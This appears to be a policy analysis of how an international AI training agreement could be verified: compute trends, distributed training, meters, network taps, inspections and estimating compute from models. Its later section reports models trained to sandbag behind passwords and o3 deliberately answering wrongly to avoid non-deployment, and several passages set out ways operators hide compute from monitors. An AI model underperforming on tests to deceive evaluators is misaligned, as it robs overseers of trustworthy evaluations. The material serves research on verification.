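| Estimate | Annual fall in compute | Range | Time from 100,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) | 28 months |
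| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | 12 months |
| MIRI | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80%) | 9 months |

The power needed falls even faster because chips also improve. If work per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year and the violator can get the newest chips, the power needed falls tenfold in 19 months at the slowest of these rates and in 10 months at Epoch AI's.

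Hidden projects may benefit less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger runs. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, small runs gain less from it, and an agreement that capped the size of training runs would slow it. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from there to 10^23. Epoch AI thinks better training data also explains a lot of the progress, and it isn't clear that those gains depend on scale.

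An agreement could also restrict research directly, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some such restriction to hold AI back for more than a few months. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, includes an eleven-year delay. Over that time, even a 2.7-fold annual fall in the compute needed would shrink a 100,000-chip run to about two chips.

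### Dividing a run among distant sites

In ordinary training, the chips exchange results at every step over very fast links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, would take 5,000 years to train this way over typical home internet connections.

Researchers have found two main ways around the problem. One is to give each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. The sites train separately and periodically combine what they have learned. In one experiment, they could go 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality. The other way is to split the model, so that each machine holds a few layers and passes compressed results to the next.

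Both methods waste some compute. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight lowers model quality about as much as cutting the training compute by a third. By extrapolation, a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a centralized one. Dividing a run therefore increases its total power use, but each site uses much less.

The largest runs of this kind are still small compared with the frontier. In late 2025, they had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind a model like xAI's Grok 4. In 2026, two more projects reported results:

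- *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) over ordinary internet links. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a run open to anyone who wanted to join. Over 40 days, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run was 63 percent as efficient as a centralized one on H100s.

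The draft agreement requires approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 FLOP, so both runs would have needed them. *Covenant-72B* also used about half the draft's outright limit of 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. It still doubts that they will catch up this decade, because the organizers would struggle to assemble enough hardware. But a network with the peak computing power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the hard limit in two of the four treaty proposals that have one.

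Large companies are also interested in dividing runs, for different reasons. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's method for training across distant data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that developers could spread a 10 GW run over 23 linked sites. The sites would average more than 400 MW, so satellites could see all of them. Dividing a run defeats physical detection only if the pieces are small, like the 5,000-chip sites in Scher and Thiergart's example.

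MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines training spread across very small clusters. MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 21 kW, a fraction of the smallest size in Koopmanschap and Barten's table. After reviewing the research and building a simulator, MIRI concluded that a violator could still train on a network of small unregistered clusters, so it added a limit on the chips' total memory. It estimates that this limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and requires the violator to use five times as many clusters.

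MIRI expects three other things to expose such a network. Governments would locate most existing chips when the agreement began, leaving few to hide. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of places, and any technician might report what they saw. Inspectors visiting one cluster might also find evidence linking it to the others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that all this would fail, although its simulator extrapolates to scales nobody has tried. The memory limit and the search for existing chips are forms of chip tracking, and the rest depend on people and inspections. None of these methods relies on satellites or power records.

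Splitting a training run across data centers creates one signal that a run in a single data center doesn't, because the chips have to send data between buildings. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, but thinks a competent violator might evade such monitoring.

### Whether chip tracking weakens as well

These trends weaken chip tracking too. If a dangerous run needs only a tenth as many chips, inspectors can miss only a tenth as many. To be sure that no hidden site could hold 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99.5 percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. That share rises to 99.95 percent for 10,000 chips and 99.995 percent for 1,000. Even the optimistic estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent falls short of all three.

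Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless expect the search for hidden sites to fail before chip tracking does, because below some size a data center looks like any other small building, and there are many more of those to check. Inspectors can follow a registered chip from the factory to a monitored building however low the threshold is. Enforcement gets more expensive as more people become able to break the agreement, and stealing enough chips in transit gets easier, but tracking does not stop working at any particular size.

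They also consider secret chip factories. As the threshold falls, a violator might need only simpler chips from a smaller factory. But the factory would still be bigger and easier to find than the data center that used its chips, so searches would stop finding data centers before they stopped finding factories.

I think this argument is convincing for new chips.

The case for chip tracking is weaker for chips that owners already have. Barnett thinks that tracking new production is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten count this hardest part of chip tracking as part of the search for hidden sites, which is partly why chip tracking looks more robust. Shavit expected old untracked chips to matter less as newer ones outperformed them, but falling compute requirements make the old chips more useful.

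For existing chips, both chip records and physical signals become less effective as the threshold falls, but at different rates. The records must become proportionally more accurate, while the outward signs of a data center mostly disappear as it shrinks from 10 MW to 100 kW. Records also keep new chips from adding to the hidden stock, but only while the supply chain stays concentrated, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect for the next several years.

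Consumer graphics cards are a more serious problem for chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis, yet these cards did most of the computing in the run that Avraham and colleagues describe. If developers could train a dangerous model on such cards alone, neither a register of AI chips nor a search for data centers would help much. Barnett expects any control based on compute to become infeasible in the extreme case where somebody could train a dangerous model on a single card.

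### The largest projects stay visible

Frontier data centers, meanwhile, are getting larger. In *Trends in AI* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Nobody could plausibly hide a site that large, so inspectors should be able to find any project that tries to match the leading companies' scale.

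A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents has 1/150 of the capacity of Colossus 2. For runs of equal length, the small cluster would need about five years of progress at 2.7-fold a year, or a little over two years at 10-fold, to train what Colossus 2 can train today. By then, the leading companies would have moved much further ahead.

How reassuring this is depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent. A small hidden site is unlikely to overtake everyone else while the lawful frontier keeps advancing, so it is a minor threat if that is the concern. But if the aim is to keep anyone from reaching a certain level of ability, the small site still gets there, only later. A cap on training would also stop the lawful frontier from advancing, so a hidden project could take the lead without keeping up with Colossus 2 or its successors.

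## Meters, network monitors and inspectors inside known data centers

Inspectors inside a declared data center can get far better evidence than satellites or utilities can provide. They can attach their own meters to the racks, monitor the network cables, read the developer's records and question the staff. These methods don't require chips with special security features, so they work on hardware that companies have already sold. They do require the host country's consent, as well as guards or cameras to prevent tampering with the equipment.

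### What a power meter on a rack can show

A meter between a site's batteries and its chips can detect the regular power swings of a training run even when the batteries smooth them out of the site's grid draw. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspectors can currently distinguish training from serving users by their computational signatures, but this may get harder as the two become more alike.

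Inspectors could also compare the energy a chip uses with the work its operator declares. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra work an operator could hide from a perfect meter. They assumed that inspectors had confirmed by other means that the declared work really ran. The most that the energy reading allows is:

hidden operations = (uncertainty in energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in overhead energy) / energy per hidden operation

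Suppose an A100 spends 42 percent of its capacity on declared work in a 16-bit format, or about 1.3 × 10^14 operations a second. Each operation could use anywhere from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules depending on the data, which at this rate is a difference of 143 W. The chip's overhead power adds another 41 W of uncertainty. An operator who chooses data that takes little energy to process for the declared work therefore has up to 184 W to spare. Hidden 8-bit operations can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 W is enough for about 3.6 × 10^14 of them a second. That is 116 percent of the chip's maximum rate in the declared format, which is possible because the chip runs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast.

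This is a worst case, and perhaps no real schedule could reach it. But the researchers also built an actual attack in which a cheating run used the same total energy as an honest run while hiding work equal to as much as 41 percent of the chip's capacity.

Extra information lowers the worst case, as the table shows. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Most hidden work they can't rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity |
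|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work really needs, from re-running it | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as two realistic AI workloads | 7.1% |
| The chip never sits cold and idle | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the chip's clock speed, and no deployable method can yet confirm that from outside. Without that confirmation, re-running the work adds almost nothing. All the measurements come from A100s, and nobody has extended the calculation to a whole facility. If the lowest figure held for H100s, a declared site with 10,000 of them could still hide about 1.5 × 10^24 operations a month, more than the lowest proposed threshold.

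The operator could also exaggerate the declared work. Baker and colleagues describe an operator who submits code containing useless calculations but never runs those calculations. Inspectors then credit the chips with work they didn't do, and the operator can use the chips for something else during that time. A power meter can therefore only supplement checks on what the chips computed.

### Recording the traffic and checking samples

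One way to check that is to monitor the data going in and out. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, describes a system meant for two rival governments that both have first-rate hackers.

1. Inspectors isolate a group of servers, so that data can enter and leave only through cables they monitor. For serving users, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips.
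2. A device called a network tap copies the traffic and computes a hash of each batch. It sends the inspectors only the hashes. The operator receives an identical copy of what the tap sends and can check that nothing else leaks out.
3. The operator stores the traffic and writes a list of what each part of it was, such as a particular model's answer to a user's question. The hashes commit the operator to this record, because altered data would no longer match them.
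4. Later, the inspectors pick hashes at random. The operator has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data center. Missing or altered data counts as a failed check.
5. Computers in the room re-run the declared computation and compare the result with the recorded output. They can also check whether the work was training, which model it used, and whether the agreement forbids that use.
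6. A verdict leaves the room only if all the computers agree. If nothing is wrong, it contains little more than the hashes that the inspectors chose.

As in Shavit's scheme, a few thousand random checks are enough, however large the data center is.

The room needs several computers because neither government would trust a machine built by the other. Cankaya notes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. In this design, each side supplies its own computers and a third party supplies another set. The parts that both sides must trust are things like optical fiber splitters, which can be as simple as two fused strands of glass and which anyone with a microscope can inspect.

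Each side can even use fast commercial AI chips that it doesn't fully trust. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Re-running a computation must also give the same answer. This is difficult because computers round numbers as they add them, so changing the order of the additions slightly changes the result. The operator would have to record details such as the chip model, the software version and how many requests the chip handled together. Cankaya has reproduced this rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

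Training is harder to monitor than serving users because the taps would have to enclose a whole training cluster or handle the enormous flow of data between its chips. In the online discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, one reply suggests starting with serving and relying on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

### Limiting what can leave unexplained

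*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, has a similar design but measures success by how little unexplained information can leave the data center. Inspectors sample outputs and check how well a permitted computation predicts each one. The better the prediction, the less information about a hidden job's results the output can carry. An operator could still run a forbidden job, but would struggle to get anything useful out of the building.

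Inspectors who know the random seed can check a language model's output by recomputing it, because the inputs and seed almost completely determine the output. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use the same fact to guard against the theft of model weights in *Defending Against Model Weight Exfiltration*. Anthropic limits uploads from its servers so that nobody can quickly copy out a model, but the servers produce about a terabyte of text a day, in which a thief could hide the weights. Recomputing the text greatly reduces the amount of data a thief could hide in it.

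The operator might also send data out by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically keep such leaks below a few kilobits a second with filters, enclosures and jamming. At one kilobit a second, a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take about 250 years to send out.

The limit is much less reassuring for hidden research than for stolen or secretly trained models. An operator might only need to learn which of two training methods worked better, which takes a single bit. The operator could then use such results to improve a lawful training run, or an unlawful one elsewhere.

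The ICML paper describes three ways to recompute the outputs without exposing secrets. The operator can do it inside an enclosure the inspectors control, or the inspectors can do it inside one the operator controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly that doesn't reveal its private data. These proofs are still slow. Cankaya cites a test in which one A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights.

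### How much of this exists

As of late 2026, several of the parts exist, but nobody has demonstrated a complete system. Network taps are ordinary commercial products, and the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator used 60 devices to capture and time-stamp its traffic. No one has built the hardwired filter Cankaya wants for removing hidden messages from network traffic. The working paper leaves open how to install the taps securely and power them, and the ICML paper only sketches a plan for a prototype.

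In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of their monitoring device in a few months. For a full system, Cankaya's target is a cost below 10 percent of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1 percent. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says it is not yet known whether factories could make enough secure taps in time.

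The field is also growing. More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss these and related methods (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). But according to *Zero-Knowledge Verification*, no technical method for verifying training exists.

Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules about data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that a treaty might cover secret military and intelligence work, so its checks would have to protect those secrets.

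### Whole-lab inspection

Governments could start much sooner if they gave up most of that secrecy. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies.

The inspectors would walk through offices and data centers, examine equipment and question employees. They would also get read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already keep much of this material, and Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies also record their employees' screens and keystrokes. AI agents could search the records for anything suspicious, and human inspectors would investigate what they found.

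With this access, inspectors could enforce rules that no outside measurement could check. They could audit the jobs using the most compute to see whether AI systems were doing AI research on their own, or enforce a ban on training certain skills while allowing safety training. Choussat and Khoja argue that this requires no new invention, since American and Soviet inspectors counted each other's warheads by hand. They think such inspections could support a slowdown for many years while engineers developed better tools.

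They mostly disagree with Harack and colleagues about how much a government would be willing to reveal. Network taps and sealed rooms are complicated because they are meant to protect the operator's secrets, and they are unnecessary if an inspector may read everything.

Choussat and Khoja address the objection that no country would expose its companies' secrets to a rival. They argue that these secrets are already easy to steal, since employees change jobs and share discoveries on company chat systems, and governments can bribe staff or hack servers. This is a reasonable point about commercial secrets, but an inspector would have legal, continuous access to nearly everything, while a spy gets only scattered pieces. The same servers might also hold customers' data and military projects.

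They also argue that the two governments wouldn't have to trust each other. Each would want to know the other wasn't building something dangerous, and a country that refused access could face export controls, sabotage of its chip suppliers, or cyberattacks on its training runs. The threat of export controls depends on the chip supply chain staying concentrated, and would be much weaker if China could make everything in that chain itself.

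A government might also keep two sets of records, or move forbidden work onto machines that inspectors never see. Choussat and Khoja expect physical access and interviews to make this very difficult. That seems right for a large run in a building full of inspectors, but it is less clear for small experiments scattered among thousands of legitimate ones.

They call their plan low-cost because companies could mostly hand over access to systems they already run, but they don't estimate how many inspectors it would need. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a better idea of the work involved. In its plan, a company logs every job with its owner, chips, running time and data, and sorts the jobs by whether they make AI more capable. An outside auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen think the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies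 would then have strong reasons to cheat. They expect extra measures to limit the error to about 6 percent.

A six percent error at Colossus 2 amounts to about 90,000 H100-equivalents. A single forbidden run using all of that capacity would reach 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

Putting outsiders inside AI companies has some support in the industry. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for embedded evaluators to police AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive wants independent watchdogs to help safeguard the technology. Accepting inspectors from a rival government would be a much bigger step.

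### Whistleblowers and interviews

Employees can tell inspectors things that the records leave out. The United Nations brief lists protection for whistleblowers as one of four routes to verification, alongside audits by people, software records and hardware checks. The protection is partly meant to let employees vouch for their employer's claims as well as dispute them. Interviews are easier to organize at a known site, where inspectors can choose whom to question and compare the answers with the logs.

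The chance that someone reports a project depends heavily on its size. If each person had, for illustration, an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, a project with 200 people would have an 87 percent chance of at least one report, while a project with 20 would have an 18 percent chance. These chances would be lower for the loyal, closely watched teams that Baker and colleagues worry about.

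Legal guarantees also do little to protect employees whose own government is breaking the agreement. Another country would have to provide a safe way to report, and probably somewhere for the employee and their family to live. Even then, inspectors couldn't treat a lack of reports as proof that there were no violations.

Unlike every other method in this section, however, whistleblowers might reveal a site that inspectors don't know about.

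### On-chip features and chip records

Chip-based verification combines features built into the chips with records of how many chips exist and where they went. The built-in features, such as the keys that sign location checks and the firmware that saves snapshots in Shavit's scheme, help inspectors establish where a particular chip is and what it has been doing.

At known data centers, meters, network taps and inspectors could do much of what chips' built-in features do. They would be better in some ways, because they work with older chips and don't require a foreign government to trust the chip's designer. Inspectors could still monitor a data center if the manufacturer refused to add security features or hackers extracted the chips' keys.

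Meters, network monitors and inspectors inside known data centers can't replace records of how many chips factories have made. Without those records, inspectors can't work out how many chips are elsewhere, even if they have perfect information about every declared site.

Whole-lab inspectors might notice signs of a hidden project, such as a group of senior researchers leaving for an unnamed employer. But a government could staff the project with people who had never worked at an inspected company. Dean and Larsen would give auditors detailed logs, but they still name "external compute" among the loopholes that worry them most.

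To deal with this problem, Choussat and Khoja would require the leading chip producers to hand over detailed production and sales records, then compare the total with the compute at declared projects. Satellite images and electricity data would serve only "as an additional precaution". Their claim that verification needs no new technology therefore assumes that the chip supply chain remains easy to audit.

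The same assumption appears in the online discussion of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*. One commenter objected that governments would keep inspectors out of classified sites. The reply was that chip tracking could ensure that no such site held enough chips to matter, and that refusing access to a known site would itself justify punishment. But if the chips came from Chinese factories and only the Chinese government had the records, foreign inspectors might not know that a site existed.

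## Estimating training compute from a finished model

Even if inspectors never find a training site, somebody may later sell, publish or leak the model trained there. If inspectors could work out from the model how much compute went into it, they would have evidence of a forbidden run without finding the chips. A developer with full records can calculate training compute fairly accurately, but inspectors would have to work backwards from the finished model.

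### From a training run to its compute

The usual rule for language models is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a paper on methods for studying how models scale, explains the factor of six. For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about twice as many. Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these N covers only the active ones.

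The European Commission (2025) recommends this rule in its guidelines on the AI Act and gives examples. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A model with 600 million parameters took more, 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

Developers can also estimate training compute from their chip-hours. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 H100-hours, which at 50 percent utilization comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A developer who has both sets of records can check one result against the other.

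Even developers' own figures can be incomplete. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, calls its figure "an estimate, not a measured total" and leaves out the reinforcement learning that came after the main training.

### From compute to ability

Training lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Researchers have trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss roughly follows

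L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A, B, a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to their results.

An inspector with the weights knows N and can measure L, so in principle the formula gives D:

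D = (B / (L − E − A/N^a))^(1/b)

The estimate of D is sensitive to small errors in the measured loss. With DeepMind's constants for Chinchilla (E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28), the formula predicts a loss of 1.94 for the model's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. A 1 percent error in the inspector's measurement of that loss could put the estimate of D as low as 0.9 trillion tokens or as high as 2.2 trillion.

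A real inspector would do worse, because the constants depend on the model's design and the quality of its data, and the measured loss depends on the text the inspector uses. Further training after the main run, such as teaching the model to hold a conversation, also changes its loss on ordinary text. Most attempts to estimate training compute from a finished model therefore start from test scores.

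### Running test scores backward

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard test results for 77 models from 21 families, one of them Meta's Llama 2. They found that one overall measure of ability, a weighted average of the scores, explained nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. Within each family, ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

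ability = w × log(C) + v

Here w is how much a family gains from extra compute, and v reflects how good its recipe is to begin with. Turning the formula around gives an estimate of compute:

log(C) = (ability − v) / w

The values of w and v differ between model families. If inspectors use Llama 2's values, they get the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to reach the same ability. Ruan and colleagues call this "equivalent FLOPs" and use it to compare models. It equals the compute the developer used only if the developer's training recipe was as efficient as Llama 2's.

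The Epoch Capabilities Index is a more current measure of ability. Epoch AI combines results from many tests, assuming that a model's expected score on each is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 percent. The scale puts Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and every other model gets a 90 percent interval around its value.

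The index uses only test scores, so inspectors would need a separate formula to convert it into compute. The one that Ho and colleagues used to measure progress in training methods can be turned around in the same way:

compute = e^((ability − b) / k)

On their scale, which uses smaller numbers than the published index, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. An inspector who used their average k of 0.168 and assumed that training methods had not changed would conclude that compute had grown 26-fold in a year. The highest and lowest values of k among the three Llama families would give estimates of 16-fold and 98-fold. All three estimates are far above the actual growth of about fivefold in the largest runs.

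Epoch AI has used test scores to estimate compute for models whose developers published too little for any other method. Its *Estimation* describes drawing a curve of scores against compute for models where both are known, then reading off the compute that matches the new model's scores. For leading models from 2024, the researchers compared them only with models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Epoch AI applied the method to 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and described the results as more speculative than most of its other estimates.

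A small error in a test score leads to a large error in the compute estimate. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. A six-point error in the score therefore makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of about three. Using many tests reduces this error, but inspectors still wouldn't know how efficient the developer's training method was.

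### The precision that a threshold needs

Suppose a model's test scores imply 10^25 FLOP of training compute if its developer used a particular year's methods, and the compute needed for a given score falls threefold each year. If the methods were a year newer, the developer needed only 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and if they were a year older, it needed 3 × 10^25. Uncertainty of one year either way about the age of the methods therefore produces a ninefold range, even if the scores are measured perfectly. Epoch AI's best guess is that progress in training methods cuts the compute needed tenfold each year, which would make the range a hundredfold.

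The European Commission asks developers to estimate their training compute to within 30 percent. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, the estimate can range from 0.7 × 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the highest acceptable estimate is less than twice the lowest.

With a ninefold range, inspectors could be confident that a model had broken a limit of 10^25 FLOP only if their central estimate was above 3 × 10^25. A developer could use twice the limit with little risk that this evidence would prove it. An honest developer whose model had a central estimate of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would fall under suspicion, because the top of the range would be 1.2 × 10^25.

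Some rules require even finer distinctions. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Test scores can't establish whether a modification crossed that threshold, because compute estimates based on them have a ninefold range.

The legal total also includes work that leaves no trace in the model, so two models with identical weights could have different totals. If a developer generates 100 examples with an AI model and trains on only the best 10, the European Commission generally counts the compute used to generate all 100. It doesn't count exploratory experiments whose only product is knowledge, or the training of a stronger model that the developer used for distillation.

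An agreement could avoid the need to estimate compute from test scores by limiting what models can do. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the Commission can impose the stricter duties on a model below 10^25 FLOP if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. Test scores would then be direct evidence of a violation. But a limit on ability applies only after a model has been trained, whereas the agreements discussed here are meant to prevent the training.

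### Why equal scores can hide unequal compute

Distillation makes a model appear to have used more training compute than it did. A distilled model learns from the outputs of a stronger model, so part of its ability comes from that model's earlier, larger training run. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for this reason.

Reinforcement learning also uses compute that the original N and D don't include. After the main training, the developer has the model attempt many problems and reinforces whatever worked. The compute needed to generate those attempts depends on their number and length. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, V3 and R1, as one because R1 is V3 with further training. R1 is much better at mathematics, so an inspector estimating compute from mathematics scores would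 assign the two models different amounts for the training run they share.

Ho and colleagues found that a forecast based on the historical trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They think the likely reason is the spread of reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

Such models also use more compute when they answer. The same weights can score higher if the model writes out more reasoning, or if the tester collects several answers and takes the most common one, so a score depends partly on how much compute the tester uses. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index takes each model's best score across settings such as the amount of thinking. Inspectors could give every model the same amount of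 compute for answering, but older models that never learned to reason at length would make little use of it, so they would be a poor basis for comparison with newer ones.

### What inspectors learn from the weights

Inspectors who have the weights learn much more than those who can only send the model questions.

| | With the weights | With questions only |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (N) | Exact | A guess from speed and price |
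| Amount of training data (D) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Chips used and length of the run | Unknown | Unknown |
| Test conditions | Inspectors run the model themselves | The developer's servers supply the answers |
| Search for hidden abilities | Inspectors can retrain the model | Inspectors can only reword their questions |

Knowing N exactly still leaves training compute uncertain, because the number of training tokens per parameter varies widely. The first of the Commission's examples had about 870 tokens per parameter and the second had 60,000, which is a 70-fold range in compute for a model of a known size. Inspectors could narrow this range using test scores, but they would then face all the uncertainties described above.

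Counting parameters can also miss entire training runs. A developer can train two models of the same size and average their weights into a single model of that size. The Commission would count the compute for both training runs, but an inspector counting parameters would see only one model.

Inspectors without the weights can't be sure which model is answering. The developer could give them a weaker version than the one it uses itself, or limit how long the model runs before answering. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to the developer's servers, which they can get only at a known site.

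### Models that underperform on tests

All of these methods assume that a model performs as well as it can, but a developer can train it to underperform. In one well-known kind of experiment, researchers train a model to answer certain questions badly unless the prompt contains a password. A violator could do the same and give inspectors a model that performs like one from an ordinary, lawful training run.

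Detecting whether a model is hiding its abilities is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), work led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team couldn't reliably identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Retraining worked better, and a single correct example was enough to make the models that had been hiding their abilities perform at full strength. However, retraining sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Retraining also requires access to the weights, or at least a developer willing to do it under supervision.

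Some models have underperformed without being trained to. OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers on a chemistry test after reading that a model with too high a score would not be deployed. The researchers had set up the situation to provoke this behavior, so the result is weak evidence of how often models do it in ordinary tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which they would need to do to underperform only when tested.

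Underperformance can only make a model look weaker, so inspectors can give more weight to a high score than to a low one, which doesn't rule out a violation. A surprisingly high score may have an innocent explanation, such as distillation or test questions in the training data, but it gives inspectors a reason to demand the training records.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's compute

Outsiders have tried to check one developer's account of its training. In December 2024, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) said that training V3 had taken 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800s, versions of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. At $2 an hour, this came to $5.576 million. Many people doubted that such a capable model could cost so little.

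DeepSeek also published V3's weights, so anyone could count its parameters and test it. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Under the 6ND rule, that takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, or a third of the chip's peak speed in a common 16-bit format. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent, so the figures are consistent.

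This check was useful because an invented number of chip-hours might have implied an impossible speed. But DeepSeek supplied both the token count and the chip-hours, and if it had used three times the reported amount of each, the implied speed would have been the same.

Test scores couldn't settle the matter either. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did no better than V3 despite taking 30.84 million H100 hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. At the chip speed used earlier, that is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who used Llama 3.1 as the yardstick would have estimated V3's compute at four times the European threshold, while DeepSeek's own figures put it at a third of the threshold. DeepSeek may have had much better training methods, or it may have been hiding more than nine-tenths of its compute, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Distillation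 was another possible explanation. Claims Journal (2025) reports that a US House committee, citing OpenAI, accused DeepSeek of using it.

In much of the public argument, people confused the cost of one training run with the cost of the whole company. In congressional testimony titled *DeepSeek*, Allen (2025), an analyst at the think tank CSIS, points out that the $5.576 million left out the hundreds of earlier experiments that made the final run possible. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and put their server spending at $1.63 billion.

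Both accounts could be true. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days. SemiAnalysis's total for DeepSeek includes at least 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. At the usual utilization, those 20,000 chips could have performed 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days, but owning them doesn't show that DeepSeek did so.

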